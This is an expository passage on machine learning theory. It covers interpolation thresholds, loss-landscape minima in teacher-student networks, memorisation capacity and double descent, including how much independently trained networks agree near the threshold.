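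Label noise can create a threshold where none existed. Suppose a network learns from labels generated by another network, the teacher. If it has the same architecture as the teacher and is at least as wide, it can copy the teacher exactly and so fit any number of clean labels. Copying the teacher does not fit noisy labels exactly, and beyond some amount of data a perfect fit becomes impossible. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) calculates that amount for large networks whose hidden units square their inputs.

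Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of each image, such as crops and reflections, which gives it more distinct inputs to fit. It should therefore raise the model size needed for zero loss, by an amount that depends on how different the copies are. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues left it out of their tests to avoid confounding the results.

### Why a large network rarely gets stuck

Gradient descent may fail to find a perfect fit even when one exists. Every minimum of a linear model's squared error is a best fit, but a neural network's loss can have poor local minima, where the loss is above zero and every small change in the parameters increases it. Geiger and colleagues argue that when a network is large enough, there are too few training examples to create such minima. They base the argument on jamming, the point at which grains packed more and more densely can no longer avoid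 pressing on one another and lock into a solid.

The network has a single output f and sorts examples into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The loss is a version of the hinge loss. An example contributes nothing if yf is at least ½, meaning that the output is on the correct side of zero by at least ½. Otherwise it contributes ½(½ − yf)² and is called unsatisfied. Each unsatisfied example corresponds to a pair of grains that press on each other.

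Suppose training has stopped at a poor minimum with m unsatisfied examples. The loss there must not curve downwards in any direction. Its curvature is the sum of two parts:

- Each unsatisfied example adds upward curvature along one direction in parameter space, the one in which its own output changes fastest. Together, m examples can add upward curvature along at most m independent directions.
- The network's output is itself a curved function of the parameters, which adds curvature in proportion to how far each example falls short of the margin. This part bends the loss downwards in some fraction C of the p directions.

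If Cp is greater than m, the number of unsatisfied examples, there are too few of these examples to offset the downward curvature of the loss in every direction. Moving the parameters in a direction that still curves downwards lowers the loss, so the point is not a minimum. A poor minimum therefore needs at least Cp unsatisfied examples. Since there are only n examples, no poor minimum can exist once p exceeds n/C.

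For tanh networks, Geiger and colleagues measured C at about 0.43, which puts the limit at about 2.3 parameters per example. For ReLU networks on random data, they argue that C is ½. But the bends in ReLU units also create sharp creases in the loss, which can hold a direction in place even where the curvature is downward. They found creases in 21 to 25 per cent of directions, which raises the limit to about four parameters per example. With 200 examples, the limits are about 465 parameters for tanh and 800 for ReLU, both well below the example network's 1,201.

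The argument assumes that C does not shrink towards zero as networks grow and that the output stays sensitive to nearly all the parameters, so it is not a proof for all networks. A bad initialisation can violate the second assumption. If every unit in one ReLU layer outputs zero on all the training data, the network gives the same output for every training input, however many parameters it has. Cooper also identifies families of stationary points in networks with at least three hidden layers, where several layers have all their weights at zero. At these points the loss curves upwards in one direction and has no curvature in any other, so it lacks the downward curvature that the argument needs. Cooper knew of no theorem that rules out gradient descent ending at such points, though random initial weights are far from them.

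Geiger and colleagues tested the prediction on random points with random labels. They began with a network wide enough to fit every example, then reduced its width at a fixed depth until training left some examples misclassified. The number of parameters at that threshold grew in proportion to the number of examples, stayed below the predicted limit, and hardly depended on the depth of the network or the number of inputs. The proportionality appeared only with long training. After short training, no network they tried could fit the larger datasets. Changing the optimiser or batch size moved the threshold slightly.

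The change at the threshold was abrupt. Networks with about 8,000 parameters fitted every example up to roughly 2.8 examples per parameter. Just beyond 2.9, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped from zero to about three quarters of the number of parameters. Here a network can fit more examples than it has parameters because each label only requires the output to lie on the correct side of a margin. This requirement is an inequality, so it does not reduce the dimension of the solution set as an equation would. If the example network exceeds every margin, its zero-loss set under the hinge loss has all 1,201 dimensions.

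When the networks had to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even, the threshold was again independent of depth. It was much lower than for random data, and the gap seemed to widen as the dataset grew. With real labels, the parameter count is therefore a worse guide to the regime when the dataset is larger.

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that adding depth increased the number of examples a network could fit by more than adding width did, even with random labels. This need not conflict with the result from Geiger and colleagues, who used only fully connected networks, since Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' comparison covered convolutional networks and vision transformers (image models that process a picture as a sequence of patches). Geiger and colleagues suggest that depth may help only in architectures that exploit structure in the data.

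### Capacity in bits

Counting examples gives a yes-or-no label the same weight as a page of text. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity in bits instead. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of random tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and predicts, usually a word or part of one. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Because the tokens were random, a model could predict them only by memorising them.

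The amount memorised is the information in the dataset minus the bits still needed to encode it using the trained model's predictions. As the datasets grew, this amount rose and then levelled off at a level roughly proportional to the model's size, with a slope of about 3.64 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,170 such sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the parameter values that store the most.

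Song and Ye (2026) measured a much lower capacity, about 0.785 bits per parameter, by training transformers on random sequences of four tokens, each with a random label. Their paper, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studies grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data.

It would be a mistake to conclude that one kind of transformer stores nearly five times as much as the other, because the set-ups differ in several ways at once:

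| | Morris and colleagues | Song and Ye |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as stored | every token in the sequence | only the label |
| Information per example | 704 bits | 6.8 bits |
| Model size | about 100,000 to 20 million parameters | about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters |
| Longest training | 1,000,000 steps | about 95,000 steps |
| Result | 3.64 bits per parameter | 0.785 bits per parameter |

Song and Ye's models had to distinguish the input sequences to attach the right labels, but their measure does not count anything the models stored about the inputs. Song and Ye also used strong weight decay, which reduced capacity in the experiments of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, and dropout, which makes precise memorisation harder by disabling a random part of the network at each training step. They describe their figure as the amount stored using their training recipe, not as an upper limit for the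 architecture.

The random-data experiment of Geiger and colleagues gives another figure for comparison, 2.8 examples per parameter. A random binary label carries one bit, so this is 2.8 bits per parameter, counting only the labels. Counting labels alone therefore cannot explain all of the difference.

A fixed number of bits per parameter also does not predict how many examples a network can fit. If it did, random labels should be easier to fit when there are fewer classes, since each label then carries less information. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged the 100 classes of an image dataset into fewer and found that random labels became harder to fit. Their explanation is that with few classes, random labelling forces many dissimilar images to share a label, which works against the network's tendency to group images by what they show.

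A network with enough capacity to memorise a dataset will not necessarily do so. Some of Song and Ye's models had more than enough capacity to store their training examples of modular division, yet they learned the general rule as soon as they fitted those examples.

### Losses that never reach zero

The three regimes are defined in terms of zero training loss, which some loss functions never reach. Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct label. For two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−yf)), where y is the label (±1) and f is the network's output. This is positive for every finite output, so the zero-loss set is empty for a network of any size. If yf is 5, the loss is about 0.007, and if it is 10, about 0.00005. Once a network classifies every example correctly, multiplying its output-layer weights and bias by a constant greater than one always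 lowers the loss further. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the weights of an over-parameterised network grow without limit under this loss and training never settles, so the learned function depends partly on when the engineer stops training.

Researchers usually call a classifier over-parameterised if it can label every training example correctly, or if it can bring the loss below some small value. These two tests can give different results near the threshold, where a network may classify an example correctly by only a tiny margin.

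Changing the targets can also remove the drift. Label smoothing replaces a target probability of 100 per cent with a lower one, such as 95 per cent. Cross-entropy is then lowest when the network outputs 95 per cent, which it can do with finite weights. But even a perfect fit to these smoothed targets has a loss of about 0.2, well above zero.

Identical inputs with different labels also keep the loss above zero, however large the network is, as they do in linear regression. If the same input appears once with target 0 and once with target 1, the lowest average squared error is 0.25, which the network reaches by outputting 0.5. If an input has label A seven times and label B three times, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives A a probability of 70 per cent, where the average loss is 0.61. Such cases are common in text, because the same opening words can continue in many ways.

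A network trained on conflicting labels has no interpolation threshold in the strict sense, but it can still have far more parameters than it needs. Minimising squared error on conflicting targets is equivalent to fitting the average target for each input exactly. If the dataset contains k distinct inputs, Cooper's count applies with k in place of n, and the set of best fits has p − bk dimensions. If the 200 examples for the one-output tanh network were 100 inputs, each appearing twice with different targets, the loss could never reach zero, but the set of best fits would have 1,101 dimensions, 100 more than with 200 distinct inputs.

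## Too few parameters: one best function or several?

Under-parameterised linear regression with full-rank data has a single best fit. This depends on the loss being convex, or shaped like a single bowl, so that every local minimum is also a global one. The squared error of a neural network is generally not convex, so even with too few parameters, the data may not determine the learned function.

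A non-convex loss can still have a single best function. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence, with no activation functions between them. Its loss is non-convex because the weights multiply one another. Yet Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that every local minimum is global, as *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (2026) notes. If the layers are wide enough to represent any linear map and the data have full rank, the network computes the ordinary least-squares function at all of these minima.

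### A single neuron with two answers

With an activation function, one neuron is enough to produce many local minima, as Auer, Herbster and Warmuth (1996), in *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*, showed. Their neuron applies the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to a weighted sum of its inputs. In one of their examples, the neuron has a single weight w and two training examples: input 10 with target 0.55, and input 0.7 with target 0.25. The squared error is

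E(w) = (σ(10w) − 0.55)² + (σ(0.7w) − 0.25)².

The first term is zero at w = 0.02 and the second at w = −1.57, so no weight fits both examples. The loss has a local minimum near each of these values:

| Weight | Output at 10 (target 0.55) | Output at 0.7 (target 0.25) | Loss | Prediction at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.013 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.064 | 0.51 |
| −1.57 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.303 | 0.01 |

Gradient descent with small steps ends at w = 0.013 if w starts above −0.53, and at w = −1.57 if it starts below. If the initial weight is drawn from a standard normal distribution, about 30 per cent of runs end at −1.57, which is the worse fit. The learned function therefore depends on the initial weight, even though the model has fewer parameters than examples.

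The worse minimum exists because the logistic function flattens out. At w = −1.57, the output for input 10 is less than a millionth, and small changes in w barely affect it, so that example contributes almost nothing to the gradient and the other example alone determines the minimum. Auer and colleagues added examples of very different sizes to construct datasets with one local minimum per example. For a neuron with d inputs, they made all but one input zero in each example. The loss is then a sum of separate losses, one for each weight, and taking one minimum from each gives a minimum of the total loss. If n examples are divided equally among the inputs, there are (n/d)^d minima, which is 25 for 10 examples and two inputs, and more than a million for 40 examples and 20 inputs.

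These datasets are artificial, and Auer and colleagues left open whether natural data can produce exponentially many minima. They also proved that there are no poor minima if the neuron can fit every example exactly. Along a straight line from any weights to a perfect fit, each output moves towards its target, so the loss never rises. With cross-entropy instead of squared error, the loss of a logistic neuron is convex for any data, and the loss on the two examples above has a single minimum, at about 0.013.

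### Copies of a minimum and different minima

A network with several hidden units has more minima than distinct functions at those minima, because reordering k different units gives k! minima that compute the same function. Minima with different training losses, however, compute different functions, since their outputs differ on the training data.

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one to five hidden units on one regression task, varying only the initial weights. The runs ended at many different losses. In 10 to 30 per cent of runs, at least two hidden units ended with identical incoming weights, so the network computed the same function as a smaller one. These networks had no biases, and adding biases removed almost all such cases.

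In some networks with biases, the weights never settled at finite values. The incoming weights of two hidden units grew more alike while their outgoing weights headed towards plus and minus infinity, and the loss kept falling very slowly. The combined output of the two units still approaches a finite limit, just as (σ(z + ε) − σ(z − ε))/2ε approaches the slope of σ as ε shrinks. Martinelli and colleagues suggest that these runs are heading for minima at infinity, in which case the function converges even though the parameters do not.

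### Students narrower than their teacher

On most tasks nobody knows what the best function looks like, so researchers often train a network, the student, on labels from a teacher network. The teacher has k hidden units with fixed weights, and the student has n. In this literature, "exactly parameterised" means that n equals k, and "over-parameterised" means that n is larger. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, point out that practitioners usually compare the number of parameters with the amount of data instead. Many student-teacher studies assume unlimited data, so the loss is the average squared error over a distribution of inputs, usually Gaussian.

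A student with fewer units than its teacher can use each unit either to copy one teacher unit or to approximate the sum of several. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied networks with the S-shaped activation function erf and teachers whose units have perpendicular incoming vectors of length 1 and outgoing weights of 1. They proved that, among all solutions that combine copying and approximating sums, the best one for a student with n units copies n − 1 teacher units and uses the last student unit to approximate the sum of the rest.

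Since the teacher's units are interchangeable, the choice of which to copy changes the student's function but not its loss. With three teacher units and two student units, there are three equally good solutions of this kind, each with a loss of 0.023. For an input of length 2 along one teacher unit's incoming vector, the teacher outputs 0.95. A student that copied this unit also outputs 0.95, but a student that merged it with another outputs 1.17. With eight teacher units and four student units, this choice gives 56 different functions with the same loss.

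The kind of solution that training found depended on the student's width relative to the teacher's. In simulations with 20 seeds per setting, every run copied n − 1 teacher units and merged the rest when the student had less than about 46 per cent of the teacher's width. Above about 60 per cent, each student unit approximately copied a different teacher unit. Between these widths, the kind of solution depended on the seed. Copying without merging had the lower loss only above about 75 per cent, so every run between about 60 and 75 per cent ended at a fit that was not the best available.

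The exact ties come from the teacher's symmetry. If its units had different outgoing weights, the loss would generally depend on which ones were copied. We also can't infer from the number of good solutions how much training runs disagree in practice. Runs of narrow image classifiers agree more than runs of classifiers near the interpolation threshold, while runs of small language models do not converge to one another.

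### Students that can match their teacher

A student with at least as many units as its teacher can reach zero loss even on unlimited data. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, found all the zero-loss solutions for ReLU networks without biases, with all outgoing weights fixed at 1 and perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1. If the student and teacher both have k units, each student unit must match a different teacher unit, which gives k! isolated global minima that all compute the teacher's function.

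If the student has one extra unit, two of its units can share a teacher unit with incoming vector v. One takes the vector αv and the other (1 − α)v, for any α between 0 and 1. Their sum is

ReLU(αv·x) + ReLU((1 − α)v·x) = ReLU(v·x),

so the function stays the same while α varies, and the global minima form a continuum. Safran and colleagues proved that all global minima of wider students have this form, with each teacher unit shared among one or more student units.

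Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that with smooth activation functions and trainable outgoing weights, one extra unit per layer also joins the k! separate minima into a single connected set. A unit whose outgoing weight is zero can change its incoming weights until they match those of a second unit. The second unit's outgoing weight can then shift gradually to the first, which leaves the second unit's incoming weights free to change. Repeating these steps reorders the units without changing the function at any point.

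With unlimited Gaussian data, zero loss means that the student computes the teacher's function. If the two differed at some input, they would differ in a small region around it, because both functions are continuous. Gaussian inputs fall in any such region with positive probability, so the average loss would be above zero. Extra width therefore increases the number of parameter settings that reach zero loss, but all of them compute the same function.

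### What changes with finite data

On a finite dataset, a student can match the teacher on every example and differ from it elsewhere. Suppose a teacher of the kind studied by Safran and colleagues has ten inputs and ten units, and a student of the same width, with 100 weights, learns from 50 examples. Near the teacher's weights, as long as no example crosses a unit's bend, the student's outputs on the training examples are linear in its weights. The examples therefore give at most 50 independent equations, which leaves at least 50 dimensions of weight settings that fit the data perfectly. With unlimited data the global minima were isolated, so moving along any of these dimensions changes the function. A student that is exactly parameterised relative to its teacher can therefore still be over-parameterised relative to its data.

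An eleventh unit raises this to at least 60 dimensions, compared with one for unlimited data. Even a very large finite dataset leaves some of the extra freedom. If two student units share a teacher unit, we can add a small vector to one unit's incoming weights and subtract it from the other's. The changes cancel on every input for which both units are on or both are off, so the output can change only for inputs very close to the bend. If the vector is small enough, no training input lies that close, and the function changes without affecting any training output. The possible change shrinks as the data become denser.

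Finite data can also create poor minima. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) analysed a single ReLU unit with a bias learning to match another such unit, the teacher. With unlimited Gaussian data and an outgoing weight that was always set to its best value, training reached the teacher from every starting point, though on some paths the unit's bend first moved far out. With finite data and ordinary gradient descent, units that started too far from the teacher's direction often moved their bends beyond all the examples. Such a unit can output zero on the whole dataset, and it then has no gradient to bring it back. The two settings also train the outgoing weight differently, so finite data may not explain the whole difference. In larger networks, Sandbrink and colleagues found that more runs reached the teacher's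 function when the outgoing weights learned faster and the hidden biases learned more slowly.

### How often students get stuck

Even with unlimited data and enough units, gradient descent often fails to find the teacher's function. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) ran it from 1,000 random starts for each combination of widths up to 20, using the same kind of ReLU network as in their later work with Yehudai. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a poor local minimum.

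| Teacher units | Equal width | One extra unit | Two extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none | none |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | none |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | none |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none |

With six units, the three runs that got stuck reached the same minimum, apart from the order of the units. Five student units nearly matched five teacher units, while the sixth pointed away from the remaining teacher unit, with a component of −0.60 along its vector. The other five offset this with a component of 0.31 each along the same vector. For an input of length 1 along this vector, the teacher outputs 1 and the student 1.54. For the opposite input, the teacher outputs 0 and the student 0.60.

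Huang and colleagues found that such minima can be grouped into families by how many student units point the wrong way, and that each family has its own loss. They simulated 10,000 starts with a 17-unit teacher. When the student had the same number of units as the teacher, 13 per cent of runs reached the teacher's function, 28 per cent ended with one reversed unit, 29 per cent with two and 19 per cent with three. Runs in the same family can still learn different functions. For example, two reversed student units can correspond to any of 136 pairs of teacher units.

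One extra unit raised the success rate to 59 per cent, and two raised it to 99.6 per cent. The size of the benefit is less certain than these figures suggest, because in a separate comparison of optimisers, Huang and colleagues report only 77.5 per cent for plain gradient descent with two extra units. The rate was 99.5 per cent when training also adjusted the outgoing weights.

Extra units help because they open new directions in which the loss can fall. Suppose a student is at a poor minimum and we split one of its units into two whose incoming vectors point the same way and add up to the original. The function and the loss stay the same, but the two vectors can now move in opposite directions. Safran and colleagues proved that, for at least one choice of unit, the wider network has a direction in which the loss falls, so the point is no longer a minimum. The proof requires the lengths of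 the student's incoming vectors to add up to at most k, which held at every minimum they found for widths from 6 to 100.

This result does not rule out new minima in the wider network. Huang and colleagues found that adding one unit eliminated the minima with a single reversed unit, but some minima with two or more reversed units remained. The remaining minima were not simply minima of the narrower network with a unit split or added.

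For some teachers, extra width does not remove all of the student's poor local minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a teacher, with two inputs and three hidden units whose incoming vectors point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. It proves that every student with three or more units has a poor local minimum for this teacher. The proof does not show how often training reaches these minima.

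Changing the architecture can remove local minima that don't fit the teacher. Zimmermann and colleagues added a linear skip connection, a trainable weighted sum of the inputs that goes straight to the output. They proved that if the student is at least as wide as the teacher, it then fits the teacher exactly at every local minimum where its outgoing weights are non-negative. This holds for any teacher whose outgoing weights are positive and whose incoming weight vectors lie in a single plane.

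## At the threshold: why networks that barely fit agree least

In linear regression, every fully converged run at the threshold learns the same function, because only one setting of the weights fits the data. But when neural networks can barely fit their data, two runs of the same training procedure agree less than they do for narrower or wider networks. Test error often peaks at about the same network size. Analysis of models simple enough to solve exactly suggests that the two effects have a common cause.

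### The peak in test error

The textbook curve of test error against model size is U-shaped. As a model grows, its test error falls while it picks up real patterns in the data, then rises as it starts to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* that the error can fall again once the model is large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and they named the full curve double descent.

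Their clearest example was a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while training adjusts only the output weights. They trained it on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and, when more than one set of output weights fitted the data, chose the set with the smallest norm. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could not classify digits at all. With more features, the error fell below the lowest value it had reached before the peak. A network with one hidden layer, with all its weights trained on 4,000 images, gave a similar curve. Because it had ten outputs per image, it reached the threshold near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

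Allerbo and Schön cite Krogh and Hertz (1991) among earlier observations of the peak, and Wilson points to work by the physicist Manfred Opper. *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* (Spigler, Geiger and colleagues, 2019) linked the peak in deep networks to the jamming threshold described earlier. The researchers trained networks with five hidden layers to classify digits as odd or even. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a sharp cusp where training first reached zero loss, and then declined slowly. The cusp came at a different network size for each of three dataset sizes, but the cusps lined up when the researchers divided network size by the measured threshold. The peak therefore occurs at the threshold rather than at a fixed ratio of parameters to examples.

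Nakkiran and colleagues found the peak in modern image classifiers, whether they varied the network's width, the training time or the amount of data. They also found it grew with the share of wrong labels, as *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) recounts. With clean labels, the peak can be faint or absent. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports a peak for convolutional networks on small colour photographs, but none for fully connected networks on 10,000 digits. Their accuracy kept rising, from 95.4 per cent at the threshold to 96.9 per cent in the largest network.

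### How far runs agree at each width

A peak in test error does not by itself show that runs disagree, since they could all make the same mistakes. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues measured the agreement directly in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022). They repeated Nakkiran and colleagues' experiment with ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They varied the network's width through a number k, which sets how many filters each layer has and is 64 in the standard network. They trained every width with Adam at a low learning rate for 4,000 passes over the data, once with correct labels and once with 20 per cent of the labels replaced by wrong ones, which were the same in every run.

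Test images alone sample the learned function sparsely, so Somepalli and colleagues looked at the space between images. Any three images define a plane, and the points on it are blends of the three. They recorded the predicted class at 2,500 points on each plane and computed two scores:

- The reproducibility score is the share of points that two networks assign to the same class, averaged over 500 planes.
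- The fragmentation score is the number of connected single-class regions in a plane, averaged over 1,000 planes. A plane divided into one frog, one bird and one aeroplane region scores 3, and a separate island of "frog" inside the bird region would raise this to 4.

They chose planes through real images because a network makes nearly the same prediction everywhere far from the data. A ResNet may assign almost every image of scrambled pixels to one class, so a score computed there would be a poor measure of what training had determined.

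With noisy labels, test error fell to a minimum at k = 4, rose to a peak at k = 10, then fell steadily. Reproducibility was high for narrow and wide networks but dropped sharply near k = 10, where fragmentation peaked sharply. With clean labels, test error had no clear peak, but reproducibility still dipped slightly and fragmentation had a small peak near k = 7. Runs can therefore agree somewhat less at the threshold without any visible effect on accuracy.

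These runs differed in their initial weights. Somepalli and colleagues found a similar curve when they fixed the initial weights and varied the random sampling of the data, which their appendix describes as a change in data order.

The planes also show what goes wrong at k = 10. At k = 4 the network leaves most mislabelled images unfitted. At k = 10 it only just fits many of them. A mislabelled image lies close to the edge of its region, and the boundaries around it are jagged. At k = 64 the mislabelled image lies in the middle of a smooth region. To fit a mislabelled image, a network must create an island of the wrong class around it. Somepalli and colleagues measured the distance from such images to the edge of their regions and found that it grew from k = 10 onwards, while test error fell. Most of the extra errors at the peak must therefore come from boundary wiggles that fitting the data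 does not require, rather than from the islands, and these wiggles differ from run to run.

The networks trained on noisy labels departed from the linear theory in one respect. Their error peaked and their agreement dipped slightly before the interpolation threshold in the strict sense. At k = 10 they still did not fit some mislabelled images, and training error reached zero only at larger widths. With clean labels, networks began to fit the training data perfectly at about k = 10.

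### Agreement under different optimisers

Somepalli and colleagues also compared optimisers in a separate experiment with ordinary training lengths and standard network sizes. They used Adam, plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and SGD with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The table gives reproducibility scores for two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and VGG) and two networks that process an image as patches (MLP-Mixer and a vision transformer).

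| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.8% | 83.7% | 87.2% |
| VGG | 81.2% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.8% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| Vision transformer | 69.6% | 75.1% | 75.2% |

SAM gave the highest agreement for every network, though its lead over plain SGD was negligible for the vision transformer. SGD gave clearly higher agreement than Adam for two networks and slightly lower agreement for the others, so the large gap for ResNet-18 does not hold in general. Higher agreement does not always mean higher accuracy either, since the vision transformer was slightly less accurate with SAM than with plain SGD.

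Two networks can also classify test images accurately yet disagree more often on other inputs. ResNet-18 trained with SGD classified 95.3 per cent of test images correctly, so two such runs can disagree on at most 9.4 per cent of them. On the planes between images, they disagreed at 16.3 per cent of points.

Distillation trains a student network on a teacher network's outputs, so the learned function also depends on the teacher. In almost every pairing that Somepalli and colleagues tried, the student's decision boundaries were closer to the teacher's after distillation than after ordinary training from the same initial weights.

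### A unique fit that changes with the seed

In the random-features model, networks trained from different seeds can disagree widely even when each seed has a single best fit. Once the first layer is drawn, training the output weights is ordinary linear regression on the hidden units' outputs. A new seed draws different features, so the regression problem and its solution change.

A case with one training example can be solved by hand. The training input is (1, 0) and the target is 1. Each of the p hidden units has no activation function and outputs ax₁ + bx₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), where the weights a and b are drawn from a standard normal distribution. The output weights start at zero, so training ends at the minimum-norm solution.

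With one hidden unit, the only output weight that fits is 1/a. At the new input (1, 1), the network then predicts

(a + b)/a = 1 + b/a.

If *a* is close to zero, the output weight is very large and amplifies *b*, which the training example does not constrain. The variance of the prediction across runs is infinite. Half of all runs give a prediction more than 1 away from the central value of 1, and about one in 16 gives a prediction more than 10 away.

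With p units, the prediction becomes 1 + Σab/Σa², where the sums run over the units. Given the values of a, the second term is a normal variable with variance 1/Σa². The run-to-run variance is the average of 1/Σa², which is 1/(p − 2) when p is at least 3. It is 1 with three units, 0.125 with ten and 0.01 with 102. The runs agree far better with 102 units than with one, even though, for each seed, 102 units leave a 101-dimensional set of zero-loss solutions and one unit leaves a single perfect fit.

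Linear regression on the two raw inputs, started from zero, predicts 1 at (1, 1) in every run. Fitting at the threshold is also unstable when the features are fixed, but every run then makes the same error. When the features depend on the random seed, the poorly determined directions differ between runs, so the same instability makes the runs disagree.

A real neural network also trains its hidden layers, so its final features depend on both the initial weights and the data. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that theorists can characterise the peak rigorously in linear, random-features and kernel models but still lack a complete theory for deep networks. For deep networks, the explanation rests on the similarity between these models' behaviour and the results of experiments such as Somepalli and colleagues'.

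### Which part of the variance peaks

A random-features model has three sources of randomness: the seed that draws the features, the sample of training inputs, and the noise in the labels. In *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020) calculated how much each contributes to test error in very large models. The error they attribute to the seed and to label noise becomes infinite when the number of features equals the number of examples. The error due to sampling stays finite, as does the bias, which is the error of the average prediction.

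This seems to make initialisation a culprit and sampling innocent, but the attribution depends on the order of the calculation. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, showed that splitting the variance in one order makes initialisation look responsible for the peak, while the reverse order makes sampling look responsible. They avoid the choice by separating out the interaction:

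- V(seed) is the variance between seeds after averaging each seed's prediction over all datasets.
- V(data) is the variance between datasets after averaging each dataset's prediction over all seeds.
- V(seed, data) is whatever remains of the total variance.

An artificial example shows why the remainder matters. Suppose the seed and the dataset each determine the result of a fair coin flip, and the prediction is 1 if the two results match and −1 if they don't. Averaging over either coin gives 0, so V(seed) and V(data) are both zero, and the interaction accounts for the entire variance of 1. Someone who varied only the seed would measure a variance of 1 and attribute it to the seed, while someone who varied only the dataset would have equal reason to attribute it to the data.

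The run-to-run variance, measured on one dataset at a time and then averaged over datasets, equals V(seed) + V(seed, data). It therefore includes the interaction, and the interaction is what peaks. Adlam and Pennington proved this for Gaussian inputs and a linear target with added noise, with no weight penalty and with the numbers of inputs, features and examples all growing in proportion. They split the data further into inputs and label noise:

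| Source of variance | At the threshold |
|---|---|
| Seed alone | finite |
| Inputs alone | finite |
| Label noise alone | zero |
| Seed with label noise | zero |
| Inputs with label noise | finite |
| Seed with inputs | infinite |
| Seed, inputs and label noise together | infinite |

The interaction arises because the smallest singular value of the feature table approaches zero near the threshold. The corresponding direction depends on how the random features line up with the training inputs. Redrawing either the features or the inputs changes that direction, and the errors along it largely cancel when averaged over redraws.

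The peak occurs even without label noise, because the interaction of seed and inputs becomes infinite on its own, but noise makes the peak higher. In the one-example model, adding noise of variance σ² to the label raises the average run-to-run variance from 1/(p − 2) to (1 + σ²)/(p − 2). This fits the slight dip in agreement that Somepalli and colleagues found with clean labels and the deep one they found with noisy labels.

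Adlam and Pennington also proved that the bias never increases as the model gets wider. Some earlier analyses had reported that the bias became infinite at the threshold, because they averaged only over label noise and so counted the differences between seeds as bias.

### Three ways to remove the peak

Early stopping works because gradient descent fits the badly determined directions last. Spigler and colleagues recorded the lowest test error that each network reached during training. This lowest error had no cusp when plotted against network size, and it was far below the final error only near the threshold. These results are a best case because the test error determined the stopping time, whereas an engineer would have to use separate validation data.

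Weight decay prevents the output weights from becoming enormous. In the one-example model with a single hidden unit, adding 0.1 times the squared output weight to the squared error changes the fitted weight from 1/a to a/(a² + 0.1). The run-to-run variance at (1, 1) falls from infinity to about 1.3, but the average prediction on the training example also drops from 1 to 0.69. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that such a penalty also suppresses the peak in large random-features models. Belkin and colleagues suggest that the peak went largely unnoticed for so long partly because statisticians who used very flexible models almost always regularised them.

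Averaging the predictions of several runs reduces the effect of the differences between them without changing the runs themselves. In Adlam and Pennington's formulas, averaging over m seeds divides every part of the variance that involves the seed by m, including both parts that become infinite. Averaging over models trained on m independent datasets also divides those two parts by m. An infinite variance remains infinite after division, so averaging a finite number of runs can't remove the peak in the idealised model. In their simulations, a tiny weight penalty kept the peak finite, and it shrank as they averaged more models.

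*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) tested averaging on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. All runs used the same data and the same wrong labels, and differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data. With 20 per cent label noise, single runs had the usual peak in test error, but the error of an average of 32 or 64 runs fell steadily as the networks got wider. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 runs reduced the peak without removing it.

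With random labels, single runs can also contradict one another confidently. Since there is nothing to learn, the best possible prediction gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10 per cent, for a cross-entropy of 2.303. Near the threshold, single runs had an average cross-entropy of 8.659, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 0.02 per cent for the test label. Cheng and Spiegel compared them with an approximate Bayesian ensemble, which averages predictions over many weight settings. They sampled these settings by adding random noise to gradient descent and favouring moderate weights. The ensemble achieved the ideal cross-entropy. However, it combines averaging with a form of weight penalty, so the plain averages of 16 to 64 runs are better evidence that disagreement between runs causes the peak.

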